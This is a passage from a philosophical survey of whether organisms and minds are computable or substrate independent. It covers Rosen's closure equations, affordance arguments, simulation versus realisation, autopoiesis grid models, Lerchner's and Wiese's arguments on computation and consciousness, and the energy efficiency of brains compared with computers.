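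However, a computer that tries to work out this f by substitution gets f(f), then f(f) applied to f(f), and never finishes. Mossio and colleagues accept this, and allow that Rosen's proof might be correct if "computable" covers only programs that always halt. They consider that definition too narrow, because any adequate theory of computation must include programs that run for ever.

They could have gone further, because Rosen's equations also have solutions that halt. For f = f(f), one solution is the program that returns its input unchanged. When given itself, it returns itself. For the full set of three equations, these programs are enough:

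- B takes any x and returns a program that ignores its own input and outputs x.
- f ignores its input and returns B.
- Φ ignores its input and returns f.

Given the food A, f returns B. Given B, Φ returns f. Given f, B returns a program that ignores its input and outputs f, which is Φ. Each program is therefore produced by another, and each stops after a step or two. So the equations alone do not show that life is uncomputable, but they also require very little, since this "metabolism" would produce the same output from any input. An argument that organisms are uncomputable has to rely on something the equations leave out.

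Some of Rosen's defenders have pointed to impredicativity. A definition is impredicative if it identifies something by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey argued in 2006 that closed systems contain such definitions and are therefore not computable. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations are circular without being impredicative. They also point out that System F, a logical system on which computer scientists have based programming languages, is both impredicative and computable. By 2008 Chemero and Turvey had accepted that there is no necessary connection between impredicativity and non-computability.

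### What the equations leave out

Time is one obvious omission from f = f(f), in which a thing makes itself at the moment it exists. In the chemical example, by contrast, the STU present now makes the SU that exists shortly afterwards, and a computer can follow this step by step. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of their material. Enactivists cannot accept either assumption because they hold that living systems are precarious. Korbak therefore proposes different parameters for the model. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) also add time to a later version of Rosen's systems while keeping the closure.

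The lambda-calculus solution has a related weakness for anyone who prefers a dynamical account. It needs a space that contains its own functions, and such a space must also have room for all pairs of its points, as if a plane fitted inside a line. Mossio and colleagues note that the smooth spaces of differential equations do not allow this, so the solution uses different mathematics from the equations for Watt's governor. The chemical example avoids this difficulty because ordinary rate equations describe it, and its closure lies in which molecules catalyse which reactions. Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues, in *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013), implemented a simple system of Rosen's type on a computer.

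Mossio and colleagues don't claim to have modelled a cell. They think it biologically implausible that B makes Φ out of f, because a cell needs enzymes to make nucleic acids but doesn't make nucleic acids out of enzymes. They suggest writing three programs, each of which writes the next and draws on whatever resources are realistic. They also suspect that a full model of life might not be computable after all, for a different reason. The inside of a cell is turbulent, and in a sufficiently chaotic system small differences grow until a step-by-step simulation departs from the true course. They admit that there is no formal argument for this. But two bacteria from the same parent take different courses and both stay alive, so a simulation could presumably simulate a bacterium well without following its exact course.

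One part of Rosen's position still holds, and Mossio and colleagues accept it. Rosen distinguished a model, whose own causes must match those of the original, from a simulation, which turns the original's causes into data. The only efficient cause in a Turing machine is the head that reads and writes the tape, and no such machine has ever produced its own head. In this strict sense, life is not computable. But this concerns what the machine makes and doesn't limit what it can calculate. Cárdenas and colleagues observe that most of the argument over simulation has been mathematical and hard to follow. Some participants were probably also arguing about different claims.

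### Uses that nobody can list in advance

A newer argument, made by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), starts from what organisms do with their surroundings. Kauffman often uses the example of a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. These uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce the next one from those already known. Existing traits also gain new uses through evolution. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. Roli and colleagues argue that no algorithm could list all the uses of an object, and that an algorithm can work only with possibilities already in its specification. They conclude that what organisms do cannot be algorithmic, because organisms keep finding new affordances.

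Jaeger and other colleagues extended the argument in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). An algorithm solves a well-defined problem, but an animal first has to work out which of the countless features around it matter. If it followed a rule for this, it would need another rule for when the first was relevant, and so on. Jaeger and his colleagues trace the ability to pick out what matters to the self-producing organisation of living things, and conclude that cognition is not fundamentally computational.

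The claim about lists is weaker than it seems, because any use that a person can describe is a finite string of letters, and a computer could print every finite string in order of length. Most of the output would be nonsense, and there may well be no general procedure for picking out the strings that describe workable uses, but people have no such procedure either. A crow with a stick needs only one use that works in its current situation, and so does a robot. The argument therefore depends on the other premise, that an algorithm can find only what someone specified for it.

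Learning systems make that premise hard to defend in any strong form. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders, apart from a penalty for straying too far. Nobody had given the agents a category for ladders or vehicles, but the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. Later the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and ride it to a shelter, which the researchers had not expected.

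Language models provide another test, because they can be given a task psychologists use to measure creativity, which is to think of unusual uses for ordinary objects. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini reported in 2023 that chatbots scored higher on average than 256 people when asked about a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle, although the best human answers matched or beat the chatbots' answers. This is weaker evidence, because the chatbots' training text must have contained many such ideas.

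Roli and colleagues could reply that riding a box was already among the possible movements in the simulated world. It was, but an animal's discoveries are also among the movements that physics and its muscles allow. A better reply is that the agents could not acquire a new way of sensing, as animals have done through evolution. However, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex had already seen something like this in 2002, when they used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One successful circuit had become a radio. It used the tracks of its circuit board as an aerial and picked up a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating the oscillation itself.

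The specification included no sensor of this kind. The algorithm's surroundings helped it find one, because it was testing physical circuits in a real room. A simulation of the circuit would have left out the nearby computer. The argument from affordances is therefore fairly persuasive about programs that run in a closed, simulated world, where only what the world's rules produce can appear. It is much less persuasive about machines that sense and act among real objects.

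The regress of rules is not a special obstacle for machines either. A bacterium's receptors bind aspartate without consulting a rule about whether it is relevant. A machine's regress can likewise end in a mechanism that simply responds. Jaeger and colleagues may still be right that nothing is relevant to the hide-and-seek agents themselves, since the researchers chose the reward. But that is the enactivists' question about whose purposes a system serves, and it would arise even if everyone agreed that organisms were computable.

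### The Sussex argument

In 2025, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands argued almost the reverse in *Strange (mental) machines*. An organism would soon fall apart if the same state in the same surroundings led to arbitrary changes, so it has to respond consistently. A consistent response is a mechanism, and algorithms describe mechanisms, so an algorithm can describe whatever holds an organism together. The organism's physical structure plays the role of a machine table. They don't mean that the organism runs a program, any more than a Watt governor does.

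They call the resulting abilities protocognition, meaning intelligent behaviour that comes from organisationally closed dynamics and needs neither life nor a mind. Their examples include certain chemical droplets and patterns in the Game of Life. They reserve "cognition" for the intelligence of living things. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) point out in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that enactivists have a similar example. *The Embodied Mind* used a ring of simulated cells called Bittorio to illustrate minimal autonomy. Bittorio changes its pattern in response to some sequences of disturbances and ignores others, and it is entirely computable.

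Consistency alone does not guarantee that a system is computable. A box that lit up when given the number of a program that eventually halts, and stayed dark for every other program, would be consistent, yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Consistency does imply computability if the system has a finite number of distinguishable states. If it has a thousand states and a hundred possible conditions around it, a table of 100,000 entries gives its every response, and a computer can always look up an entry in a finite table. Organisms may well have finitely many distinguishable states at any precision that matters to them, though the table would be enormous, and the computing resources needed to simulate a real cell are a problem in themselves.

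In the 2026 paper, however, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands conjecture that computation cannot explain all cognitive phenomena. Their main example is agency, meaning a system's ability to decide for itself what to do. If each state follows mechanically from the one before, they see no point at which the system could make a decision, and our experience of agency would have to be false. They suggest that organisms might exploit a non-computable influence, which would have to be very small because too much disruption would destroy the consistency that keeps the organism alive. They acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated undecidability in the physical world.

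They support this with another experiment, in which Garvie and colleagues evolved hardware circuits, transistor by transistor, to control robots that steered by vision. The circuits depended on electrical side effects peculiar to the chip, and they worked much worse on another chip or even on another part of the same one. Simplified copies and algorithms based on a detailed analysis failed to reproduce the behaviour. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands find it hard to imagine how anyone could show that such dynamics are computable. But the failures show only that the analysis missed something. A model that included more of the chip's physics might succeed, and the experiment gives no evidence of a process that no algorithm could follow.

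The argument about agency is also open to doubt. Many philosophers hold that a decision is mine if it results from my own beliefs and aims, even mechanically. A random influence would not obviously help, since I have no more control over a decaying atom than over any other cause. If agency did need such randomness, a machine could have it too. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands use radioactive decay as their example of something non-computable in nature, and a robot connected to a Geiger counter could base its decisions on that decay.

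## Does a simulated organism have the capacities of an organism?

A computer that calculated everything an organism does might still produce only a very good description of an organism. John Searle gave the best-known version of this doubt in a 1980 paper, remarking that nobody supposes "a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched". Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, stress that Searle did not think only brains could have minds. He allowed that a machine could think if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's, but denied that running a program could be enough to give it those powers.

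The standard reply is that simulated arithmetic is arithmetic. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator and someone types in 17 + 25, the 42 that appears is the real sum. David Chalmers generalised this point, arguing that a simulation of something is a real instance of it if being that kind of thing depends only on the pattern of causes among the parts. This suggests testing whether a property remains when the material changes but the pattern stays the same. Addition remains, but wetness disappears because it consists in what water does to skin and cloth.

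### Memory, learning, regulation and self-production

A simulated organism can fairly clearly learn and remember. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, discusses *Creatures*, a computer game in which the user raises small animals called norns. Each norn starts with about 1,000 artificial neurons and 5,000 connections, and has a crude body chemistry of 255 imaginary substances. The user teaches it what to eat by tickling its nose or slapping its bottom with the mouse. Boden says that words like "eat", "food" and "hungry" strictly need inverted commas when applied to norns, but that "learn" does not, because their individual histories really do change their behaviour. That seems right, since a slap alters the strengths of connections stored in the computer, which changes what the norn does next time. A rat's memory of an electric shock is also a lasting physical change, caused by an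 event, that affects later behaviour.

A simulated organism has the general capacity to regulate, but not the capacity to regulate glucose. If a program keeps a norn's glucose level steady, the computer really does hold something within limits and correct disturbances to it. But that something is a stored number, just as the student's electronic governor regulated voltages, not an engine.

Whether a simulated organism produces itself depends largely on what counts as a product. In Tom Ray's Tierra, another program that Boden describes, strings of computer code copy themselves and compete for memory. Some evolved strings lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours'. This is real copying, and the strings compete for real memory. But when a simulated cell makes an enzyme, the computer only changes the values at existing memory addresses. A functionalist can say that the enzyme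 is the new pattern of values, just as a new paragraph on a screen is a new thing even though it adds no pixels. This is a reasonable account of the pattern, but it leaves out the work of collecting and joining matter, which uses a large part of a real cell's energy.

Precariousness is the hardest to judge. If someone deletes the enzymes from a simulated cell, its membrane falls apart. This is a real causal fact about the computer's states, so the simulation preserves the pattern of dependence. Yet the memory that stored the membrane still works, and the user can save the cell to a disk and restart it a year later. The simulated cell is therefore precarious under the rules of the program, but the physical processes that run it do not depend on the cell maintaining itself. Enactivists define precariousness in terms of processes, so they have to say whether they mean the simulated processes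 or the physical ones.

### Simulating life and realising it

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee drew a similar distinction for life in 1989. *The logical mechanisms of life* (Rocha, 2026) quotes his view that a simulation stands for something else symbolically, whereas a realisation is a material model that implements functions. Pattee added that an accurate simulation may tell us nothing about how well a realisation works. For example, even a perfect simulation of a heart pumps no blood, but a mechanical heart may keep a patient alive without looking anything like the original.

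Christopher Langton, who organised the first conference on artificial life, took the opposite view in the same volume. He thought the word "artificial" applied to the parts of a system but not to the processes that emerge from them. One of his examples was Boids, a program in which simulated birds move in flocks. Langton admitted that boids are physically nothing like birds, but considered their flocking as genuine as that of real birds.

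Rocha replies that one needs a theory of flocking to call both cases flocking, and that people design programs like Boids to fit such a theory. This is a fairly mild objection for flocking, where the choice of definition matters little. Boids flock if flocking means that each individual adjusts its direction and speed to those of its neighbours, but not if it means moving through the air together. Langton and Pattee's disagreement about life, however, was mostly about how to define it.

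Pattee proposed that artificial organisms, even those in a computer, might count as realisations of life if they came to make measurements, meaning that they sorted their environment into categories themselves. A bacterium's receptors do this when they bind some molecules and ignore others, and the bacterium builds the receptors. In most simulations, the programmer has already decided which differences exist. The evolved circuit that picked up a nearby computer's radio signal comes closer to what Pattee had in mind, since nobody had given it a sensor for that. It was also a physical circuit, which may have helped it detect the signal. In *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee later criticised models of artificial life that disregard elementary physical laws.

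### Boden on metabolism

Defenders of virtual life often point out that computers need energy too. Boden replies by separating three things that "metabolism" might mean.

The weakest meaning is dependence on energy. Virtual creatures meet it because they vanish if the computer is unplugged, but a volcano depends on energy too. A stronger meaning requires each individual to have its own supply of energy and spend it on its activities. Norns do not qualify, since their energy is a number in the program. Grey Walter's mechanical "tortoises" of around 1950 did, because they ran on batteries and stopped what they were doing to recharge.

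Biologists use a still stronger sense, in which an organism uses energy to build and repair its own body as well as to move it. It uses what it takes in to make energy-carrying molecules such as ATP, stores some of the surplus and gets rid of the waste. Boden thinks this is essential to life. No virtual creature does it, and neither did any robot she knew of. She allows that an artefact with a chemistry unlike ours, possibly without carbon, might really be alive.

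Boden considers the objection that metabolism could be dropped from the requirements for life. She answers that the only reason to drop it is a functionalist view of life that already assumes the conclusion. This sensibly places the burden of proof on those who would drop metabolism, since it is central to biology and biologists have given no sign of finding it dispensable.

However, Boden's argument is about life. She rejects Maturana and Varela's view that all living things have cognition, and she says that norns learn. Inferring that norns have no cognition because they are not alive requires weak continuity, the claim that only living things have minds, and her argument does not support that claim.

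### A cell made of grid squares

Maturana and Varela themselves used a computer to illustrate self-production. In 1974 they and Ricardo Uribe published a model in which three kinds of particle move about on a grid of squares:

- A catalyst turns two neighbouring particles of substrate into a link.
- Links bond to one another and form chains.
- A link sometimes falls apart into two particles of substrate.

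Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and free links cannot. So if a chain closes around a catalyst, new links build up inside it. When a link in the chain falls apart, one of these free links may drift into the gap and repair the chain.

In the 1990s Barry McMullin tried to reproduce the model and found that the membrane did not repair itself under the published rules. The free links bonded to one another inside the membrane, leaving too few to fill the gaps. McMullin then examined the original program and found a rule that the 1974 paper had not mentioned, which stopped free links from bonding near an existing chain. He and Varela reported in 1997 that the membrane repaired itself once they restored this rule.

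A computer can therefore produce a boundary that repairs itself, but the effect is more delicate than the original paper suggested. The model also falls short of full self-production because none of its rules makes or destroys a catalyst. The "cell" maintains its membrane but not the catalyst on which everything else depends. The imaginary chemical system with the catalysts STU and SU is stricter, since it has to replace both catalysts.

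Maturana and Varela required a living system to produce itself in physical space, and they never claimed that the model was alive. Boden notes that the model produces itself only in the space of the grid. Varela (1997) wrote that simulations of life could be "only a help, not a reconstitution", and predicted that all functionalist approaches to life would fail.

A ring of links on a grid may not be a boundary. Suppose the grid is 100 squares wide and the computer stores it row by row. The squares above and below a given square are then each 100 addresses away from it, with many unrelated squares in between. Nothing in the chip surrounds the addresses that stand for the inside of the cell.

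The ring nevertheless has a real effect. While it is intact, the values that represent a catalyst never appear at the addresses for the outside, but if someone erases a few links, they eventually do. The ring is a boundary in the sense that it limits what can influence what, as a firewall does. In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, Gaul (2025) treats the theory of autopoiesis as useful partly because it defines a cell's organisation independently of its molecules, and under such a definition a boundary may only need to limit influence. But a real membrane holds molecules back through its own physical properties. In the computer, the catalyst stays inside because a processor looks up the positions of the links and does not move it past them, not because the links themselves hold it back.

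Randall Beer took the idea of life on a grid further in papers from 2004 onwards, applying Maturana and Varela's theory to the glider, a pattern in the Game of Life. In this game, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider has five squares that are on, and after four steps the same shape reappears one square further along a diagonal. Beer counts the surrounding "off" squares as the glider's boundary. He describes the glider as a network of squares whose states depend on others nearby, and which together produce both the pattern and its boundary.

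A glider is also easy to destroy. In one of its phases it looks like this, with X for "on":

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| · | X | · |
| · | · | X |
| X | X | X |

If someone turns off the middle square of the glider's bottom row, only two squares are on one step later, and none are on two steps later. Beer worked out which disturbances a glider survives and how it changes in response to each. In Maturana and Varela's terms, these disturbances and responses make up its cognitive domain.

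The glider is a useful example because we can check every claim about it. It appears to have closure and even precariousness, since any square that is on will go off without support from its neighbours. It clearly lacks adaptivity, because nothing in it detects threats and avoids them, so by Di Paolo's standard it does not make sense of anything. Anyone who wanted to exclude it as a mere simulation would also have to explain what it simulates, because the Game of Life is not a model of any particular organism.

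### Lerchner's argument about computation

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to replace Searle's rainstorm example with a general argument. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that computation is a description that only a conscious being can supply, and therefore cannot produce consciousness.

Lerchner starts with the usual account of what it means for a machine to run a program. Someone pairs the machine's physical states with the program's abstract states, and the pairing works if the physical changes always match the program's steps. Physics supplies the voltages, some of them stable, but not the decision to treat every voltage in a certain range as the symbol 1. Lerchner calls this decision "alphabetization" and the person who makes it the "mapmaker".

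An electronic gate whose output is high only if both inputs are high illustrates Lerchner's point. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes AND. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same gate computes OR. His own example is a series of voltages that could represent a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of share prices.

He then asks where the abstract states come from. He thinks they are concepts, and that a being can form a concept such as "red" only by experiencing red and picking out what those experiences have in common. On this view, computation requires concepts and concepts require experience, so explaining experience by computation gets the order backwards. The machine's voltages alone cause what it does, and it would run the same way if its symbols meant nothing.

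Lerchner denies that sensors and motors would help. A robot's sensor produces a voltage, a converter turns this into a number on a scale an engineer chose, the program produces more numbers, and the motors turn them into movement. He compares such a robot to a weather model that receives live data from weather stations but still does not become the atmosphere. He adds that if the program did produce experience, the chip would have to be capable of it because of its material alone, whatever program it ran. Bishop and Nasuto trace the argument about sensors back to Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for symbols he does not understand. Searle said that a camera would only give the man more symbols.

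Much of Lerchner's argument is only about consciousness. He expects AI systems to become extremely capable, and he grants that sensors can connect a robot's symbols to things in the world. Nothing in his argument suggests that a robot cannot remember where its charger is. The argument would apply to cognition more widely if having any concept required experience, as he believes. But he supports this mainly by distinguishing a real concept of red from a mere statistical grouping of red things, and a functionalist will deny that experience has to be what makes the difference.

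### Replies to Lerchner

Functionalists can reply that the gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, however anyone labels the voltages. They can say that minds depend on facts of this kind, which do not depend on a mapmaker, rather than on whether somebody calls the gate AND or OR.

Kanai and Ma (2026) develop a position along these lines in detail in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They agree that a computation which exists only in an observer's description could not make anything conscious. They therefore require a system's computational states to be real divisions within it that affect how it responds when disturbed. In their terms, a system that meets this requirement realises a computation, whereas one that merely stands for something else simulates it. A system can meet the requirement without being made of the same material as the original.

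They illustrate the requirement with two values, x and y, and an input u, all of which are 0 or 1. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and u was 1. The output is x. One can build at least three machines that give the same outputs:

| Machine | How it works | What happens if someone tries to hold y at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Two memory cells, which it updates at every step | They fix one cell, and x is 0 from the next step on |
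| Unfolded circuit | A separate pair of components for each step | No single component is y, so they have to fix one at every step |
| Lookup table | A stored output for every possible series of inputs | There is nothing to fix |

For 20 steps, the table would need entries for more than a million input series. Observers who saw only the outputs could not tell the machines apart, but the machines respond differently to interference. Kanai and Ma count only the loop as realising the original structure.

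Their main conclusion is that if consciousness depends on this sort of internal organisation, anything that realises the organisation is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. They do not claim that all simulations are conscious or that any present computer is. Simulated water does not wet the computer, but it may have the causal role of water within its own world, where it can make a virtual body float.

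Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against the related view that computation is a real property of physical mechanisms. They object that the physical facts alone do not settle how to divide a mechanism into states or where to draw its boundary, so someone has to choose. That may be true, but the same is true of biology. A physiologist who studies digestion must decide whether the bacteria in the gut are part of the animal, and nobody concludes from this that digestion exists only in the physiologist's description.

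Two other steps in Lerchner's argument look weaker. A neuron's ion channels open because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, so the claim that physical processes alone cause what happens applies to brains too. Lerchner would answer that in a brain the pain is part of the physics. A functionalist can say the same about a suitable computer, so the argument gives no independent reason to treat the two differently. It also doesn't follow that a chip would have to be conscious whatever program it ran. Different programs put the same chip through different physical changes, and a brain can be awake or under anaesthetic without changing its material.

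Lerchner allows that a non-biological system with the right physical constitution could be conscious. He denies that a program could be enough, but does not say which physical properties would suffice.

### Wiese on causal flow

In 2024, Wanja Wiese proposed a more specific difference between a simulation and its target. He argued that even a functionalist who believes the right neural computations are sufficient for consciousness need not accept that a simulation of those computations is conscious.

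Wiese used the free energy principle, which describes an organism as a set of internal states that affect one another and interact with the environment through a boundary. An ordinary computer keeps its memory separate from its processor, so the number that represents one neuron never acts directly on the number that represents the next. The processor fetches the first number, does a calculation and writes the result somewhere else. Wiese concluded that the simulation describes the brain's causal flow, the paths by which its parts influence one another, but does not have it. The 1974 model is a small example, because the processor keeps the catalyst in, rather than the simulated links.

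Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal power of a system's physical parts, leads to a similar conclusion. Kanai and Ma mention an argument by Findlay and colleagues that a stored-program computer could match another system's functions perfectly and still differ from it in consciousness.

An advantage of Wiese's argument is that it identifies something engineers could change. Hardware whose parts acted on one another directly might have the right causal flow even if it were made of silicon. It is less clear why the causal path should matter, since neurons also act on one another through intermediaries, such as the chemicals that cross a synapse. Kanai and Ma accept ordinary memory cells as the loop in their example, provided that changing one cell affects the other in the right way.

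The difference does show up when someone interferes with the processor itself. Stopping the processor for a second stops every influence in the simulated brain at once, and no single part of a real brain has that effect in the same way. Whether the two systems have the same organisation therefore depends on whether this kind of interference counts. Kanai and Ma count only interference that belongs to a system's own physical organisation, but they leave open what level of detail matters for consciousness. Sending influences through a processor seems irrelevant to memory and learning, because tests for them do not depend on how a stored value reaches the place where it has its effect.

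### One cell in three versions

The imaginary cell that turned round when its energy was running low can show where these positions disagree. It died if its energy fell to 2 units.

- **The simulated cell** is a program on a chip. Its sugar, position and energy are numbers, and the chip runs on mains electricity.
- **The steered robot** runs the same program, but a light sensor supplies the values for sugar, and the program's decisions turn a set of wheels. The energy is still a number in the program, and an engineer keeps the robot's battery charged.
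- **The foraging robot** has a solar panel, and the program reads the actual charge in its battery instead of calculating an energy level. If the charge falls to 2 units, the memory loses the program. Nobody has a copy, so the robot stops for good.

| Position | Simulated cell | Steered robot | Foraging robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | It has a simple memory of its last energy loss, and something like hunger if a virtual body is enough | Its memory is the same, but its "hunger" does not depend on what the robot needs | A real shortage now causes the state that makes it look for power, as in hunger |
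| Boden | Its memory can be real, but it has no energy of its own | It spends real energy but does not collect it | It collects and spends its own energy, but does not build or repair its body, so it is not alive |
| Biological enactivist | It is a model of sense-making | Someone else chose the limit that it avoids | It has a limit of its own, but does not produce itself |
| Lerchner | The program produces no experience | The sensor only supplies more numbers | The battery reading is one more number, and only the robot's physical constitution could make it conscious |
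| Wiese | It lacks the causal flow of its target | The wheels make no difference to this | The same is true unless the robot has a different kind of hardware |

The steered robot is awkward for functionalists because its energy value can fall to 3 while its battery is full, making it hurry towards the light needlessly. Putnam's standard for pain required sensors that normally signal bodily damage. By a similar standard, a state unrelated to the body's actual energy supply does not count as hunger. A functionalist can therefore treat the power supply as part of the causal role, as it is in the foraging robot, rather than as a mere detail of the hardware.

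The foraging robot is at least as awkward for enactivists. Its steering depends on its memory, its memory on its charge, and its charge on its steering. If any of the three failed, the others would soon stop too. They therefore form a closed and precarious network as enactivists usually define those terms, and the rule for turning round provides a little adaptivity. An enactivist who denies that the robot engages in sense-making has to insist that a system must generate its identity as well as sustain it. The robot does not meet that requirement, because an engineer assembled it and wrote its program, and it cannot make a new wheel if one breaks.

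This answer is consistent, but it implies that having something to lose and acting to avoid losing it, as the running robot does, is not enough for having a purpose. It also matters where the robot's parts came from and who would have to replace them. People cannot replace most of their neurons either, although their cells constantly rebuild the molecules inside them. The enactivist therefore has to explain why rebuilding at that level matters to having a purpose, when keeping a whole system going apparently is not enough.

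## Do living cells do something that other materials cannot feasibly do?

Enactivists object that the foraging robot did not build itself and cannot rebuild itself. Other critics think that living cells process information so efficiently that no other material could do the same work with the energy, space and time available to us. If they are right, a silicon mind might be possible in principle but never exist.

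### Thagard's energy argument

Thagard sketches an argument with four steps:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

He uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. His evidence includes the human brain, which makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses around 20% of its energy. He thinks our ancestors could support such a brain only after they learned to cook, because cooked food yields more energy for the same effort. He also points out that a Turing machine has no power supply. We therefore cannot infer how long general-purpose computers take, or how much energy they use, from the fact that they can all compute the same functions.

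Thagard admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not be transitive (A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C). Even where the chain holds, it may show only that the material affects how much energy a process needs, not whether the process can happen. Lamps need energy to give light, and how much they need depends on what they are made of, but a filament bulb using about 60 watts and an LED using 9 give the same amount of light. Thagard's own conclusion, that substrate independence fails in important real cases, is suitably modest, and he does not think it makes artificial intelligence impossible.

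The argument is stronger where energy affects speed, since an animal that recognises predators too slowly will not survive. Polger and Shapiro remarked that one could build a neural network out of almost anything, and Thagard replies that a network made of toilet paper would be too slow and fragile to be useful. A functionalist can accept this, because timing is part of a causal role. But silicon does not have that problem, since transistors can switch billions of times per second and neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times.

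Thagard also appeals to energy use when he criticises the thought experiment in which surgeons replace neurons one by one with silicon chips. The chips are too large to fit among the neurons, their timing is different, and they run on electricity instead of glucose. These are serious problems for the thought experiment, but an artificial mind built from scratch would not have to fit inside a skull.

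### How large is the gap?

Chirimuuta quotes a 2025 paper in which Sharna Jamadar and colleagues estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, "up to six orders of magnitude" more. The ratio of these figures is about 118,000, which is five orders of magnitude. Even so, the cluster uses as much energy in an hour and a half as a brain uses in twenty years.

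However, the brain and the cluster do different jobs. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 51 seconds. A person who spent five minutes writing a similar answer would use about 1.4 watt-hours in the brain alone. Google's figure leaves out the energy for training the model, and the person's brain would also be doing many other things during those five minutes. But for some individual tasks, the machine may already use less energy than the brain.

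But Thagard cites a 2020 estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart that an artificial network as large as a whole brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, about as much as a nuclear power plant produces. Neuromorphic chips, whose electronic parts work somewhat like neurons, need far less power. They save energy mainly by keeping memory close to where the chip uses it and by sending signals only when there is something to send. The table scales two of these chips up to brain size, first by number of neurons and then by number of connections, assuming 86 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each.

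| System | Neurons | Power | Scaled up by neurons | Scaled up by connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 86 billion | 17–20 W | – | – |
| IBM's TrueNorth (2014) | 1 million | 0.07 W | 6 kW | 240 kW |
| Intel's Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | Up to 2,600 W | 190 kW | 17 MW |

These rough figures exclude the energy needed to link so many machines together, and Intel's figure is a maximum for a more flexible system whose artificial neurons can learn. The results range from about 300 to about a million times the brain's power use. That is a lot of power, but large data centres already use more than 17 megawatts.

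However, the artificial neurons in these machines are extremely simple. If the brain's abilities depend on chemistry that the machines don't reproduce, the table greatly understates the resources needed to match the brain.

### Practical medium independence

Chirimuuta's concept of practical medium independence is meant to deal with this problem. A system's functionality is practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

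- **Feasibility:** people could feasibly implement a formal description of the system in a fundamentally different material.
- **Completeness:** that description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities that researchers have found in the system.

Silicon and living cells are fundamentally different in her sense, but two kinds of metal are not. "Feasibly" means within a reasonable estimate of the resources available to humans, without unrealistic new technology. For the brain, she considers only cognitive functions, not jobs such as maintaining the cell membrane.

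An ordinary digital computer meets both conditions, because its designers made sure that a fairly short description covers everything that matters to what it computes. Meeting both is hard with brains. Current artificial neural networks are feasible but incomplete, since they leave out the chemical processes that affect how animals learn. A simulation of every molecule might be complete, but nobody could run it. A neuron contains something like 100 trillion atoms, and simulations that track individual atoms usually advance by about two millionths of a billionth of a second per step. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 1,600 years to simulate one second of one neuron's activity, even if it needed only one operation per atom at each step.

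A useful model does not need to include every atom. For example, a biochemist can often predict how a reaction will go from the concentrations of the chemicals involved. Chirimuuta therefore needs a reason to think that no description between these two levels of detail would be both complete and feasible.

She finds one in evolution. Imagine using your forearm to send signals to someone across a field. If you can only raise or lower it, each position carries one bit of information. If the other person can tell eight angles apart, each position carries three bits. Exploiting the way the arm moves lets you send more information with each position, but it makes mistakes more likely and the code harder to transfer to something that doesn't bend. Analogue computers exploit their materials in this way, and Rahul Sarpeshkar showed in 1998 that they can in principle use much less energy and fewer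 components than digital ones, though with less precision. A digital computer ignores most of the physical properties of its parts, and even uses energy to keep them from interfering, for example by running a fan.

Neurons take a lot of energy and material to build and run, so natural selection favoured brains that made the most of what their cells could already do. Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, and that the brain uses electrical impulses, or spikes, which need more energy, only for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time. Chirimuuta reasons that if the fine details of the material made no difference to cognition, the brain would be wasting much of its capacity, and natural selection would have removed such waste. The details therefore probably matter, which makes the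 brain's functions hard to move to another material. She adds that the brain need not be perfectly efficient for this argument to hold, only much more efficient than a system whose functions could easily be moved.

Evolution plausibly made use of many properties of cells, but relying on all of them would have been risky, because the details of a brain's chemistry constantly change. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. They varied the strengths of the connections and the numbers of ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage. More than 400,000 versions, including some with very different settings, produced a rhythm like a real lobster's, so the circuit does not need one exact combination of values to work. However, all the versions had the same basic kinds of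 parts, so the study does not show whether something other than ion channels would work.

### What neurons do besides firing

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao argues that evolution has entangled the brain's metabolism with its information processing, and that few materials could therefore perform the resulting functions.

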